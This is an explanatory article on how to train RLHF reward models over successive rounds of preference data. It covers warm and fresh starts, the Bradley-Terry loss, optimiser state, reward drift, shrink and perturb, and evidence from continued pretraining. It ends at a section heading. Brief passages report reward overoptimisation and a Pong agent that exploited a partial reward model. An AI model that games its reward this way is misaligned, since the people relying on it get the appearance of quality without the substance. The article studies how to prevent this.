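# Training Reward Models on Accumulating Preference Data: Optimisation Schedules and Warm Starts

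## Reward models, rounds of feedback and what training can carry over

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems towards goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. A person picks the better of two outputs, such as two answers to the same question. Each such judgement is called a comparison, whether it comes from a person or from a program that simulates one. A neural network called the reward model learns from many comparisons to score individual outputs, with preferred outputs scoring higher. A second model, the policy, then learns to produce outputs that earn high scores. The policy could be the language model that writes a chatbot's replies or the agent that chooses the moves in a video game.

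Developers often work in rounds. In each round, they collect a batch of comparisons, update the reward model and train the policy against it. The next batch compares outputs from the updated policy. From the second round on, developers already have a trained reward model, the old comparisons and the internal state of the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights), and they have to decide what to do with each. A warm start begins the round's training from the previous round's reward model weights. A fresh start goes back to the same initial checkpoint every round, usually a pretrained or instruction-tuned language model with a new scoring layer on top.

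### Why one batch of comparisons is not enough

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots using three processes that ran in parallel. The agent acted in its environment and adjusted its policy to earn more predicted reward, a human compared pairs of short clips of its behaviour, and the reward network was continually fitted to all the comparisons collected so far. A version with simulated judgements that gathered every comparison at the start of training did badly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long, repetitive rallies. The researchers attributed this to the agent visiting different situations as it learns. A reward model trained only on the early ones captures just part of the true goal, and the agent then maximises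 that part. The experiment varied when the comparisons were collected, but did not compare warm starts with fresh ones.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes this argument precise for language models. The first batch consists of pairs written by the initial policy. With unlimited pairs of this kind, training would find the best possible reward model for that policy's outputs. But the policy changes, and a different reward model would generally best match human judgement on the new outputs. The old reward model does no better on those outputs than the new optimum and typically ties with it only before the first policy update, and more comparisons from the initial policy do not close the gap.

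The argument assumes, realistically, that no setting of the network's weights reproduces human judgement exactly. A network with such a setting would not have to trade accuracy on some outputs for accuracy on others. Limited data adds a second problem, in which the network assigns wrong scores to inputs it never saw in training. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) describe this as misgeneralisation in *RLHF Deciphered*. Either problem can lead to overoptimisation, where the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls.

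An alternative to collecting new comparisons is to reweight the old ones, as Ackermann and colleagues do. After a set number of policy updates, they retrain the reward model, multiplying each comparison's loss by the probability that the current policy would write that pair of outputs, divided by the probability that the initial policy would. This beat standard RLHF on a summarisation task and a chatbot task without any new labels. Reweighting probably cannot replace new rounds of feedback indefinitely, because their bound on the estimation error grows with the largest weight, and as the policy changes, fewer of the old pairs resemble what it now writes.

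Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, that commercial vendors deliver new comparisons weekly and that a typical contract might run for six weeks. Developers want the compared outputs to come from the current family of models, although Lambert concedes that the need for this is not well documented. *PrefPI* (2026) applies the same reasoning outside language, to steering policies into behaviour unlike their training data. It updates the reward model with new feedback at every iteration so that the reward model's data change as the policy does.

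### The loss and its gradient

The standard way to turn comparisons into a training signal is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, derives the loss from it in a few steps. Each item has a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers item A to item B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Neural networks naturally output numbers that can be negative, so write each strength as e raised to a score r. For a prompt x with two outputs A and B, the probability becomes

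P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Call the difference between the two scores the gap, d. If A is the output that the judge preferred, training should make σ(d) large, and the usual loss for that comparison is

L = −log σ(d).

This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88.

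The optimiser uses the gradient, which is (σ(d) − 1) × ∇d. The factor ∇d is the direction in weight space that widens the gap fastest. The factor σ(d) − 1 lies between −1 and 0, and its size, 1 − σ(d), is the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. That size is 0.88 when the model ranks a pair the wrong way round by 2 points, 0.5 for a tied pair, 0.12 for a correct gap of 2, and 0.007 for a correct gap of 5, so a pair ranked correctly by a wide margin hardly moves the weights.

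With a warm start, a minibatch (the comparisons whose gradients the optimiser combines into one step) might contain 90 old comparisons that the carried-over model already separates by 5 points, and 10 new ones whose two responses it scores about equally. The old comparisons contribute 90 × 0.007, or about 0.6, and the new ones contribute 10 × 0.5, or 5. If the ∇d factors are of similar size, the new comparisons have roughly eight times as much influence on the step, despite making up a tenth of the minibatch. The old comparisons gain influence only once training on the new ones has narrowed the old score gaps. After a fresh start, the new scoring layer has learned nothing about either group, so each comparison, old or new, has about the same influence.

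But the ∇d factors are not always of similar size. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts* that this factor depends on the distance between the network's internal representations of the two outputs. In the final scoring layer the gradient is exactly proportional to that distance, and for the rest of the network they derive an upper bound with the same dependence. When they grouped pairs with nearly equal gaps, the gradient still grew with the distance. In their benchmark, reasoning pairs, which may differ by a single logical slip, had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients of any category. Dividing out the distance improved accuracy on that category by over 5%. When data accumulates, batches may therefore produce gradients of different sizes even when the model is equally wrong about them. If the policy improves and its two outputs grow more alike, later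 batches could produce weaker gradients. This is an inference from the formula, since Xie and colleagues trained on fixed datasets.

The gradient shrinks as the gap grows, but it never reaches zero. If the network ranks every training comparison correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss, and doubling them again lowers it further, so no finite set of scores minimises it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, sets out the known result for linear classifiers with losses of this type. If some setting of the weights classifies the data without error, the size of the weights grows without limit during training, roughly as the logarithm of training time, while their direction converges. A reward model is a linear classifier of this kind if only its final scoring layer is trainable. For a network that trains all its layers, the result is only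 suggestive.

When judges disagree about a pair, the loss is lowest at a finite gap between the two scores. If 73% of them prefer A to B, that gap is 1. But when a dataset holds only one judgement for each pair, a large network trained on it repeatedly may learn to fit the mistaken judgements too. Lambert notes that developers typically train reward models for only one epoch, or full pass over the comparisons, to avoid overfitting.

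### What each round has to settle

Developers choose which comparisons to train on and, separately, which weights to start from. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) lists three options for the data: the latest batch alone, all batches joined together, or a sample from them. A store of old comparisons that supplies such samples is called a replay buffer. A team can use a fresh or warm start with either all the data or only the new batch, though a fresh start on the new batch alone discards the past. The phrase "retrained the reward model each round" could describe any of these combinations.

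The optimiser brings a further choice that is easy to overlook. Most large language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, and both keep two running averages for every weight in the network. With g for the current gradient, the updates are

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

and the optimiser then moves the weight by −η × m / √v, where η is the learning rate. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The average m smooths the direction, and v rescales the step, so that weights with habitually large gradients do not take habitually large steps. Both averages start at zero, which would bias them downwards, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ at step t to compensate. As Zhao puts it, the averages have effective memories of about 1/(1 − β₁) and 1/(1 − β₂) steps. At the common defaults of 0.9 and 0.999 that means about 10 steps for m and 1,000 for v.

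Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, covers roughly the last thousand steps, which can be longer than a round. A pass over 10,000 comparisons in minibatches of 64 takes about 156 steps, after which about 86% of the weight in a carried-over v still belongs to earlier rounds. If the new batch brings gradients ten times as large as those reflected in v, all pointing the same way, then after ten steps Adam is moving each weight by about 4.6 times the learning rate per step. If the developers had reset the averages, it would move each weight by the learning rate itself.

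Resetting the averages makes m / √v equal to plus or minus 1 on the first step, whatever the size of the gradient. Every weight with an appreciable gradient therefore moves by a full η, including weights that the previous round had already tuned well. These figures follow from the update rule alone, and they show that a "warm start" that keeps the averages is a different procedure from one that resets them.

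AdamW adds weight decay, which multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where λ is a small constant. Zhao explains that this is done outside the adaptive step because otherwise the shrinkage would also be divided by √v, and weights with different gradient histories would shrink at different rates. Decay counteracts the endless growth of scores on separable data, but it does not keep a warm-started model near the previous round's checkpoint, because it pulls the weights towards zero.

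The remaining choices are the learning rate, the minibatch size and the number of passes. A learning-rate schedule sets how the step size changes during training, and many schedules end close to zero. A team that continues from the final checkpoint of such a schedule can keep the low rate and learn slowly from the new batch, or raise the rate again (re-warming) and risk disturbing what the model has already learned. Minibatch size and the number of passes together determine how many steps the round contains. For 10,000 comparisons, one pass in minibatches of 100 takes 100 steps, while four passes in minibatches of 500 take only 80, even though they use every comparison four times.

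### Two kinds of drift that accuracy does not show

Reward drift is a change in the offset, scale or ranking of a reward model's scores from one version to the next. Reward models are usually checked by their accuracy on held-out comparisons, which can detect changes in ranking but not in offset or scale.

Offset drift follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. Add a constant to every score, or any amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and the gap for a given prompt becomes

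(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Adding the same offset to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the comparison probabilities nor the loss. The comparisons therefore don't determine the offset, and two reward models can agree on every pair even if one scores all responses to some prompts 3 points higher than the other does, and all responses to other prompts 5 points lower.

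What this does to the policy depends on how the policy trains. In RLHF for language models the objective usually includes a KL penalty, a cost on how far the policy's output distribution moves from that of a reference model. Zhao derives the policy that is optimal under such a penalty of weight β:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. An offset c(x) multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor and cancels. The ideal policy is indifferent to it. The training around the policy may not be. A fixed cut-off for acceptable scores changes its meaning when the offset moves, a chart of average reward across rounds becomes unreadable, and any running estimate of expected reward that the policy's training algorithm keeps from the previous version is suddenly wrong. Christiano and colleagues normalised their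 rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation, on the ground that the comparisons leave the position of the rewards open.

Scale drift directly affects the policy. Multiplying all scores by c changes the exponent from r / β to c × r / β, which is the same as r divided by β/c. Doubling the scores therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty. The policy's odds of writing output A rather than output B are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(d / β), where d is A's score minus B's.

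| Score gap | Predicted probability that A is better | Factor on the policy's odds at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 54.6 |

Both rows rank A above B, so held-out accuracy is identical. But if the scores double while β stays at 0.5, the optimal policy becomes much more extreme, and β would have to rise to 1 to restore the old one. The formula describes the exact optimum, which practical training only approaches, so a real policy may shift by less.

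The comparisons constrain the scale of the scores but not their offset. When judges disagree in stable proportions, the loss is lowest at a particular gap between two responses' scores. When the network can fit every comparison, the data set no limit on the scores' growth, and their scale depends on the length of training, the learning rate and the weight decay. This is one reason to expect more scale drift from a chain of warm starts, which keeps adding steps to the same weights, than from fresh starts of fixed length. Normalising the scores each round removes a common change of scale and a common offset, but not an offset that varies by prompt. It also erases any growth in the gaps that reflected better evidence.

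### The cost of going over old comparisons

One reason to carry training over between rounds is to save compute. Suppose each of ten rounds brings 10,000 new comparisons. A team that starts fresh every round and makes one pass over everything collected so far processes 10,000 comparisons in the first round, 20,000 in the second and 100,000 in the tenth, for a total of 550,000. A team that uses each comparison once processes 100,000 in total. The ratio between the two totals is (T + 1)/2 for T rounds, which is 5.5 at ten rounds and 25.5 at fifty.

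| Schedule, one pass per round | Comparison passes over ten rounds | Passes over a round-one comparison in the final model's history |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start, all comparisons so far | 550,000 | 1 |
| Warm start, all comparisons so far | 550,000 | 10 |
| Warm start, new batch plus 10,000 random old comparisons | 190,000 | 3.8 on average |
| Warm start, new batch only | 100,000 | 1 |
| Fresh start, new batch only | 100,000 | 0 |

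If each round makes one pass over its data, a warm start does not by itself reduce the amount of training. The saving comes from leaving out old comparisons. A warm start makes this acceptable because the old weights retain some of what those comparisons taught. That learning may still be lost during the new round, since no term in the loss keeps the weights near the checkpoint they started from.

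The second row has a different problem, because ten rounds of warm starts on the full collection train the network ten times on the oldest comparisons and only once on the newest. The network therefore trains most on the outputs that the current policy is least likely to write. A team that trained for one epoch per round to avoid overfitting would still have trained for ten epochs on its first batch.

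Whether a factor of 5.5 matters depends on what the rest of the project costs. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a full run in their Atari experiments cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 human labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Lambert describes a labelling contract of around $500,000 as small. Some teams with label bills of that size may well pay for the extra passes, particularly since warm-started image classifiers can be less accurate on new images than networks trained from scratch on the same data.

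## Warm starts in image classifiers and in continued language-model pretraining

Much of the controlled evidence on warm starts comes from image classifiers. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) split a set of labelled images into two random halves. They trained one network on the first half until it converged, then continued training it on both halves. They trained a second network on both halves from random initial weights. Both networks classified the training images almost perfectly, but the warm-started one made more mistakes on images outside the training set.

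The experiment covered three image collections: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which hold small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and SVHN, which holds photographed house numbers. The classifiers were ResNet-18 (an 18-layer convolutional network), a three-layer perceptron and a logistic regression. Each trained with either Adam or plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in minibatches of 128 and at a learning rate of 0.001. These are some of the accuracies on held-out images, in percent:

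| Data and model | Optimiser | First half only | Warm start, then all data | Random start, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SGD | 41.7 | 51.7 | 56.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adam | 70.5 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-10, perceptron | Adam | 36.0 | 36.1 | 39.4 |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | Adam | 31.8 | 33.3 | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Adam | 31.5 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | Adam | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.6 |

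Ash and Adams used neither data augmentation nor learning-rate schedules, so the absolute accuracies are low for networks of this kind. On CIFAR-10, the warm-started ResNet was less accurate than one trained from scratch, by 4.5 points with SGD and 3.6 with Adam. These differences are large relative to the gain from the extra data. With Adam, adding the second half of CIFAR-10 raised accuracy by 7.5 points over a network trained on the first half alone when training restarted from scratch, but by only 3.9 with a warm start. Warm starting achieved about a third of the available gain on CIFAR-100, and almost none of it for the perceptron on CIFAR-10. If preference comparisons behaved like this, a team would pay for new labels and lose about half of their benefit.

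With Adam, the ResNet's gap nearly vanished on SVHN, which is an easier task. Warm starting barely hurt logistic regression on any of the three datasets. Logistic regression has a convex loss surface, so training tends towards the same solution from any starting point. The same holds for a reward model in which only the scoring layer is trainable, so a warm start probably does it little harm.

The size of the first round matters too. When Ash and Adams varied the share of CIFAR-10 that the network saw first, the gap was widest for small shares and narrowed as the share approached the whole dataset. But when 1,000 new images arrived at a time and the network trained to convergence on everything so far, the gap grew as the data accumulated. In a chain of warm starts, each round inherits the effects of the first small rounds on the weights. A late round is therefore not necessarily safe, even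 though the tenth of ten equal batches adds only a ninth to the data already collected.

Ash and Adams saved the network every five epochs during its first phase of training, warm-started from each checkpoint, and found that a few epochs on the partial data were enough to lower the final accuracy. They did not test a single epoch, which is typical for reward models. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) and *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) move further from that setting. In both, a network that starts with a tenth of the data makes 1,000 passes over it before the rest arrives.

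### Attempts to close the gap by tuning

Tuning the learning rate and minibatch size let some warm-started ResNets match fresh ones, but the warm start then saved no training time. Ash and Adams tried every combination of four minibatch sizes from 16 to 128 and three learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, and let the settings differ between the first and second phases. The warm-started networks that matched took about as long in their second phase alone as a fresh network took to train.

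Ash and Adams measured the correlation between each network's weights at the start and end of the second phase. In the warm-started networks that generalised well, the final weights had little correlation with the starting weights, which suggests that training had largely erased the first phase. The settings that worked in effect started training again, and used a lot of compute to do so.

Regularisation helped both kinds of network but did not close the gap. With a strong penalty on weight size, the fresh ResNet reached 72.7% and the warm-started one 63.9%, although both figures varied widely between runs. Penalising overconfident predictions and training on adversarially altered images also left gaps of at least two points.

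Adding random noise to the old weights before the second phase brought the warm-started network's accuracy closer to that of a fresh network, but training took much longer. Without noise, the warm-started network reached 50.8% in 13.6 minutes. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, it reached 54.4% in 165 minutes, while a fresh network averaged 55.2% in 34 minutes. Noise large enough to remove the harm from warm starting also destroyed most of what the network had learned.

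### Shrink and perturb

The remedy that Ash and Adams propose is to multiply every weight by a constant before each round and then add a little noise:

θ ← λθ + p, with 0 < λ < 1 and p drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero.

Setting λ to 1 without noise gives an ordinary warm start, and setting it to 0 leaves only the noise, which is effectively a fresh start. For example, if three weights are 0.50, −0.20 and 0.05 and λ is 0.6, shrinking gives 0.30, −0.12 and 0.03. Adding noise draws of 0.008, −0.013 and −0.004 gives the starting weights for the new round, 0.308, −0.133 and 0.026. In practice, Ash and Adams take the noise from a scaled-down, randomly initialised network, because different kinds of weights need different amounts of noise.

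Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident while preserving its decisions. In a network of L layers with ReLU activations (which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero) and no bias terms or normalisation, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies every output by λ to the power L, so the ranking of the outputs stays the same. With three layers and λ = 0.6, the outputs fall to 0.216 of their original size, which increases both the loss and the gradients on familiar examples.

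Ash and Adams found that new images produced much larger gradients than old ones in their warm-started networks. Shrink and perturb brought the two closer together, which they think explains the method's success. The Bradley-Terry loss creates the same imbalance between old and new comparisons. If shrinking reduced an old pair's score gap from 5 points to 1.08, its gradient factor would rise from 0.007 to 0.25, half that of a new pair whose two responses receive equal scores.

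This arithmetic may not hold for reward models built on language models, because their normalisation layers rescale the internal signals and can undo the shrinkage. If only the shrinkage of the scoring layer had an effect, the gap would fall from 5 to 3 and the old pair's factor would rise to just 0.05. The method would also shrink the rewards at the start of each round, adding another source of scale drift.

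On CIFAR-10, the ResNet was trained with shrink and perturb over many rounds, with 1,000 new images per round. With λ = 0.6 and a noise scale of 0.01, it matched the accuracy of networks trained from scratch each round and trained much faster. Some smaller values of λ gave better accuracy than fresh starts and were still faster. Warm starts also did significantly worse than fresh ones in a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and shrink and perturb closed the gap.

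The whole network has to be shrunk and perturbed. When Ash and Adams did this to only the last layer, the results were no better than those of a plain warm start. Similarly, attaching a new scoring layer to the body of last round's reward model will not repair the harm from a warm start if that harm lies in the features the body computes.

### Loss of plasticity

Researchers have since studied the warm-start gap as part of a wider problem called loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning from new data the longer it has been training. In a survey, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a difference between two losses on the newest task:

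(loss after training from the carried-over weights) − (loss after the same training from random weights).

A positive value means the network would have done better without its history. The definition allows for an intervention on the weights between tasks, such as shrink and perturb, so it can also measure how much a remedy helps. Klein and colleagues review around 50 remedies and find that general-purpose regularisation often outperforms methods designed to preserve plasticity.

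A network may lose the ability to fit new training data, or it may fit the data but generalise badly. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish these two problems in an experiment whose conditions resemble a reward model team's choices. Agents collect jewels in small mazes, and 100 new mazes arrive each round. In one condition the new mazes replace the old ones, much like a warm start on only the latest batch of comparisons. In another the new mazes join the old ones, like a warm start on all the comparisons so far.

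When new mazes replaced old ones, agents that kept their weights earned clearly less reward than agents whose weights were reset every round. When the mazes accumulated, earlier rounds helped the warm-started agents on the training mazes, but these agents still generalised worse to unseen mazes than the reset agents. A team that keeps all its preference comparisons and monitors only the training loss could miss this problem.

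Shrink and perturb, a penalty on large weights, and a penalty on distance from the initial weights each reduced both problems to some extent in every condition that Juliani and Ash tested. Resetting only the final layer failed in every condition, which agrees with what Ash and Adams found for image classifiers. Layer normalisation restored performance on the training mazes but was inconsistent on unseen ones, so language models, which already contain it, are not guaranteed to avoid the warm-start gap.

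Combining remedies doesn't always help, either. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with noisy sensors. Periodically resetting the networks helped on the two harder tasks but not on the third, and resets combined with layer normalisation did worse than resets alone at every level of sensor noise.

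Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, offer an explanation that connects the warm-start gap to the learning rate. In networks with normalisation layers, the overall size of the weights has little influence on the output, so what counts is how large an update is relative to the weights. For Adam they define the effective learning rate as

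η / ‖θ‖,

where ‖θ‖ is the norm, or overall length, of the weight vector. If the norm doubles during the first round while η stays at 0.001, the effective rate halves. The network can still fit new data by adjusting how it uses its existing features, but it hardly changes the features themselves.

In a test on CIFAR-10, convolutional networks were trained for 70 epochs on 10%, 50% or 100% of the images and then for another 70 on all of them. When the weights were rescaled to their original norm throughout training and the learning rate was raised again for the second phase, the final accuracy was the same whatever share of the images the first phase used. Raising the rate without controlling the norm worked less well. The updates were of similar size, but the network's internal features changed noticeably less in the second phase.

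This explanation also fits shrink and perturb, since multiplying all weights by 0.6 raises the effective rate for Adam by a factor of about 1.7. It fits less well with the failure of weight penalties in Ash and Adams' experiment, because those also restrain the norm. The penalties probably failed because a small norm is not enough if the learning rate itself stays low. Lyle and colleagues showed that re-warming can recover the lost accuracy, but they gave every network the same 140 epochs, so they did not test whether a warm start then saves compute.

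### Updating a language model with new text

Warm starts look better in continued pretraining. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of one) in a large body of text. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, asked whether a pretrained model can learn a new body of text as well as a model trained from random weights on the old and new text together.

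Ibrahim and colleagues started with models trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection. The models had 405 million or about 10 billion parameters. The new text was either SlimPajama, a newer English collection of about the same size, or 200 billion tokens of German web pages. At the start of the new phase, they reset the optimiser's running averages, raised the learning rate linearly to its old peak of 0.0003 and then lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. Some runs also replaced some of the new tokens with an equal number of old ones, to keep the total compute the same.

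The table gives the loss per token on held-out text, where lower is better.

| Model and new text | Training | Old text | New text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405M, English | Continued, no replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| 405M, English | Continued, 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| 405M, English | From scratch on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| 405M, German | Continued, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
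| 405M, German | Continued, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| 405M, German | From scratch on both | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 10B, English | Continued, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 10B, English | Continued, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| 10B, English | From scratch on both | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

With some replay, the continued models matched the average loss of the models trained from scratch or came within 0.02 of it. Updating an existing model with the new English text took 300 billion training tokens, while starting again took 600 billion. The continued models were slightly better on the new text but slightly worse on the old. This bias towards recent data might be useful for reward models, because the policy no longer produces outputs like those in the first batches, but it would be less useful if the policy later began producing such outputs again.

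Replaying a small share of old text prevented much of the forgetting. When the smaller model trained on German without replay, its loss on the Pile rose from 2.17 to 3.56. With 1% old text the Pile loss was 2.83, and with 10% it was 2.46, while the German loss was 1.13, compared with 1.11 without replay. At 50% the Pile loss fell to 2.24, but the German loss rose to 1.22. The right share depended on how much the new text differed from the old. For newer English text 5% was enough, while 25% gave a good balance for German.

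Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, use the model's losses to determine the share of old examples. At each step they assemble a pool of old and new candidate examples twice as large as the minibatch. An old example's score is its current loss minus its loss under the model before the update began, which measures how much the model has forgotten. A new example's score is its current loss minus its loss under a model already specialised in the new text, which measures how much is left to learn. The model trains on the higher-scoring half of the pool.

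When they adapted a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model to legal text, the method reduced forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on general text, to 0.071, from 0.125 with a fixed 10% replay share that did equally well on the legal text. Qwen3.5-9B's original training data are not public, so they replayed Nemotron's data instead and reduced forgetting from 0.075 to 0.031. The method needs an extra pass through the model to score the candidates, and the specialised model must be trained in advance.

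The same score would be easy to compute for comparisons. If an old pair's gap has fallen from 5 points to 1 since the last round, its loss has risen by 0.31, while a fall from 5 to 4 raises the loss by only 0.01. Because the Bradley-Terry gradient is already larger for the first pair, selecting pairs by their score would mainly save the compute that random sampling uses on old pairs the model still ranks correctly by a wide margin.

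### What re-warming does by itself

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the learning rate separately from replay. Models kept at the low final rate of the first phase forgot the least, but models whose rate was raised and then lowered again learned the new text considerably better, whether it was English or German. A higher peak rate increased both learning and forgetting.

How quickly the learning rate rose made little lasting difference. Ibrahim and colleagues raised it over 0%, 0.5%, 1% or 2% of the training steps. Jumping straight to the peak caused a temporary spike in the loss, but after 50 billion tokens all four versions were about equal. However, a rise over 1% of the English run takes about 1,300 steps, more than eight times as many as a reward model round with 10,000 comparisons in minibatches of 64. A spike that is temporary in pretraining could therefore last longer than the whole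 round.

Some of the forgetting comes from the learning rate rather than the new data. Ibrahim and colleagues re-warmed a model while continuing to train it on the Pile, its original training data. Its loss on the Pile still rose, by up to 0.1 with the old peak rate and 0.2 with twice that rate. With the newer English text, the increases were 0.35 and 0.45. The models were slow to recover even when the data had not changed. A team that re-warms its reward model every round should therefore expect some disturbance to the old scores, even if the new comparisons resemble the old ones.

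This seems to conflict with Lyle and colleagues' finding that re-warming repairs a warm start. The results probably differ because the old data is handled differently. In their experiment the old images stayed in the training set, so the network could relearn whatever the high learning rate erased. In continued pretraining most of the old text is gone, so anything the model overwrites is likely to stay lost unless replay restores it. For reward models, re-warming would therefore be reasonable when a team trains on all its comparisons and riskier when it trains only on the new batch.

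### Holding the rate constant and decaying a copy

A schedule with a constant phase avoids repeated re-warming. The version that Ibrahim and colleagues tested has four phases. The rate rises once to its peak, falls to an intermediate level and stays there for as long as new data keep arriving. When the developers need a finished model, they lower the rate rapidly to its minimum. If the constant rate is η_const and the minimum is η_min, the rate after a fraction s of this final decay is

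η = η_const × (η_min / η_const)^s.

The next round resumes from the checkpoint saved before the decay, not from the finished model, so in effect the developers decay only a copy for release.

The sketch below covers four rounds of 1,000 steps each. Learning rates are multiples of the minimum, with a peak of 10 and a constant level of 5. The final decay takes 100 steps.

| Round | Re-warmed every round | Main line at a constant rate | Copy for release |
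|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 up to 10, down to 1 | 0 up to 10, down to 5, then constant | Branches at step 900, 5 down to 1 |
| 2 | 1 up to 10, down to 1 | 5 | Branches at step 1,900, 5 down to 1 |
| 3 | 1 up to 10, down to 1 | 5 | Branches at step 2,900, 5 down to 1 |
| 4 | 1 up to 10, down to 1 | 5 | Branches at step 3,900, 5 down to 1 |

Halfway through its decay, each copy trains at a rate of about 2.2. The copy and the main line both train on the last 100 steps' worth of data, so branching adds 400 steps, or 10%, to the main line's 4,000. However, the main line's rate never has to rise from 1 back to 10. The decay can also begin at any point, so nobody needs to know in advance how much data a round will bring. This helps when labels arrive late or in uneven batches.

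The schedule changes how successive releases of a reward model are related. The policy trains against the released copy, but the next release continues from the main line, which does not include that copy's final decay. Next-token loss does not measure how this affects the offset or scale of rewards, so a team that adopted the schedule would have to measure the drift between releases.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained the smaller model on three successive portions of SlimPajama, each of 100 billion tokens, and found that it reached about the same loss with the constant phase as with repeated cosine decay. They reset the optimiser between portions, which caused a sharp rise in the loss, but the models on the constant schedule recovered immediately. All three portions came from the same collection, and they caution that a long constant phase might do worse over more data or when the data change.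 They ran each experiment only once because of the cost.

*Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) tests learning-rate schedules on data that change during training. The researchers trained a 570-million-parameter language model on English web text, then code, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. They also trained an image model to fill in hidden parts of everyday photographs, then scenes, then satellite images. The constant-phase schedule beat repeated cosine decay in both settings, and the researchers recommend it as the default for continued pretraining. They cite earlier work on CLIP, a model that links images with text, in which re-warming tended to lower final performance.

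At least one large developer has used this approach. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, DeepSeek continued pretraining DeepSeek-V2 from a checkpoint whose learning rate had not yet decayed. After 6 trillion more tokens, with 30% replay, the model was much better at writing code and had kept most of its ability in ordinary language. This was a single production run with no re-warmed run for comparison, so it shows that the approach can work at scale but not that it is better than re-warming.

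### Starting again from a pretrained model

Warm starts reduced accuracy by several points in the image experiments but barely hurt performance in continued pretraining with replay, though the two sets of experiments differed in several ways. Ash and Adams trained networks at a constant learning rate until they fitted a small dataset almost perfectly. Ibrahim and colleagues re-warmed the learning rate and made a single pass over hundreds of billions of tokens, far more than their models could memorise. Reward models fall somewhere between these cases because they usually train for one epoch, as in pretraining, but on datasets small enough for a large network to memorise.

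Both results are also hard to apply directly to reward models, because the fresh networks in them start from random weights, while a fresh reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model. Developers therefore choose between pretrained weights and the same weights after several rounds of training on comparisons. Those rounds add little training compared with pretraining, and they may not have changed the network's features enough to cause the damage that Ash and Adams observed. But a fresh start from pretrained weights also gives up much less than one from random weights, which weakens the case for a warm start.

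In one experiment, Ash and Adams pretrained a ResNet to convergence on one image collection, then trained it on varying fractions of another. Pretraining often helped when the second dataset was small, but beyond some size random initial weights frequently gave better results. For some dissimilar pairs of collections, random weights were better at every size. Shrink and perturb, with λ at 0.3, did at least as well as the better of the two options. The crossover point is weak evidence about language models, because these were small classifiers pretrained on labelled images and language models' pretraining is far broader.

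None of these experiments compares the two starting points that matter for reward models, the latest checkpoint and the original pretrained model. A test would train a pretrained model on several rounds of preference comparisons, then train both the latest checkpoint and a copy of the original model on the same accumulated data. The original model would need a new scoring layer. Klein and colleagues' definition of plasticity loss would fit this test if the pretrained weights replaced the random ones.

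Shrink and perturb would need a similar change. Suppose a weight was 0.50 after pretraining and 0.54 after the last round. With λ = 0.6, the original rule shrinks it to 0.324 before adding noise. Doing this to every weight would probably damage the underlying language model. Shrinking only the change since pretraining gives 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.524, which keeps the pretrained value and 60% of what the comparisons added. Juliani and Ash had success with a similar idea, a penalty on distance from the initial weights, though their agents' initial weights were random.

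## Game-playing and simulated-robot agents with a continuously trained reward model

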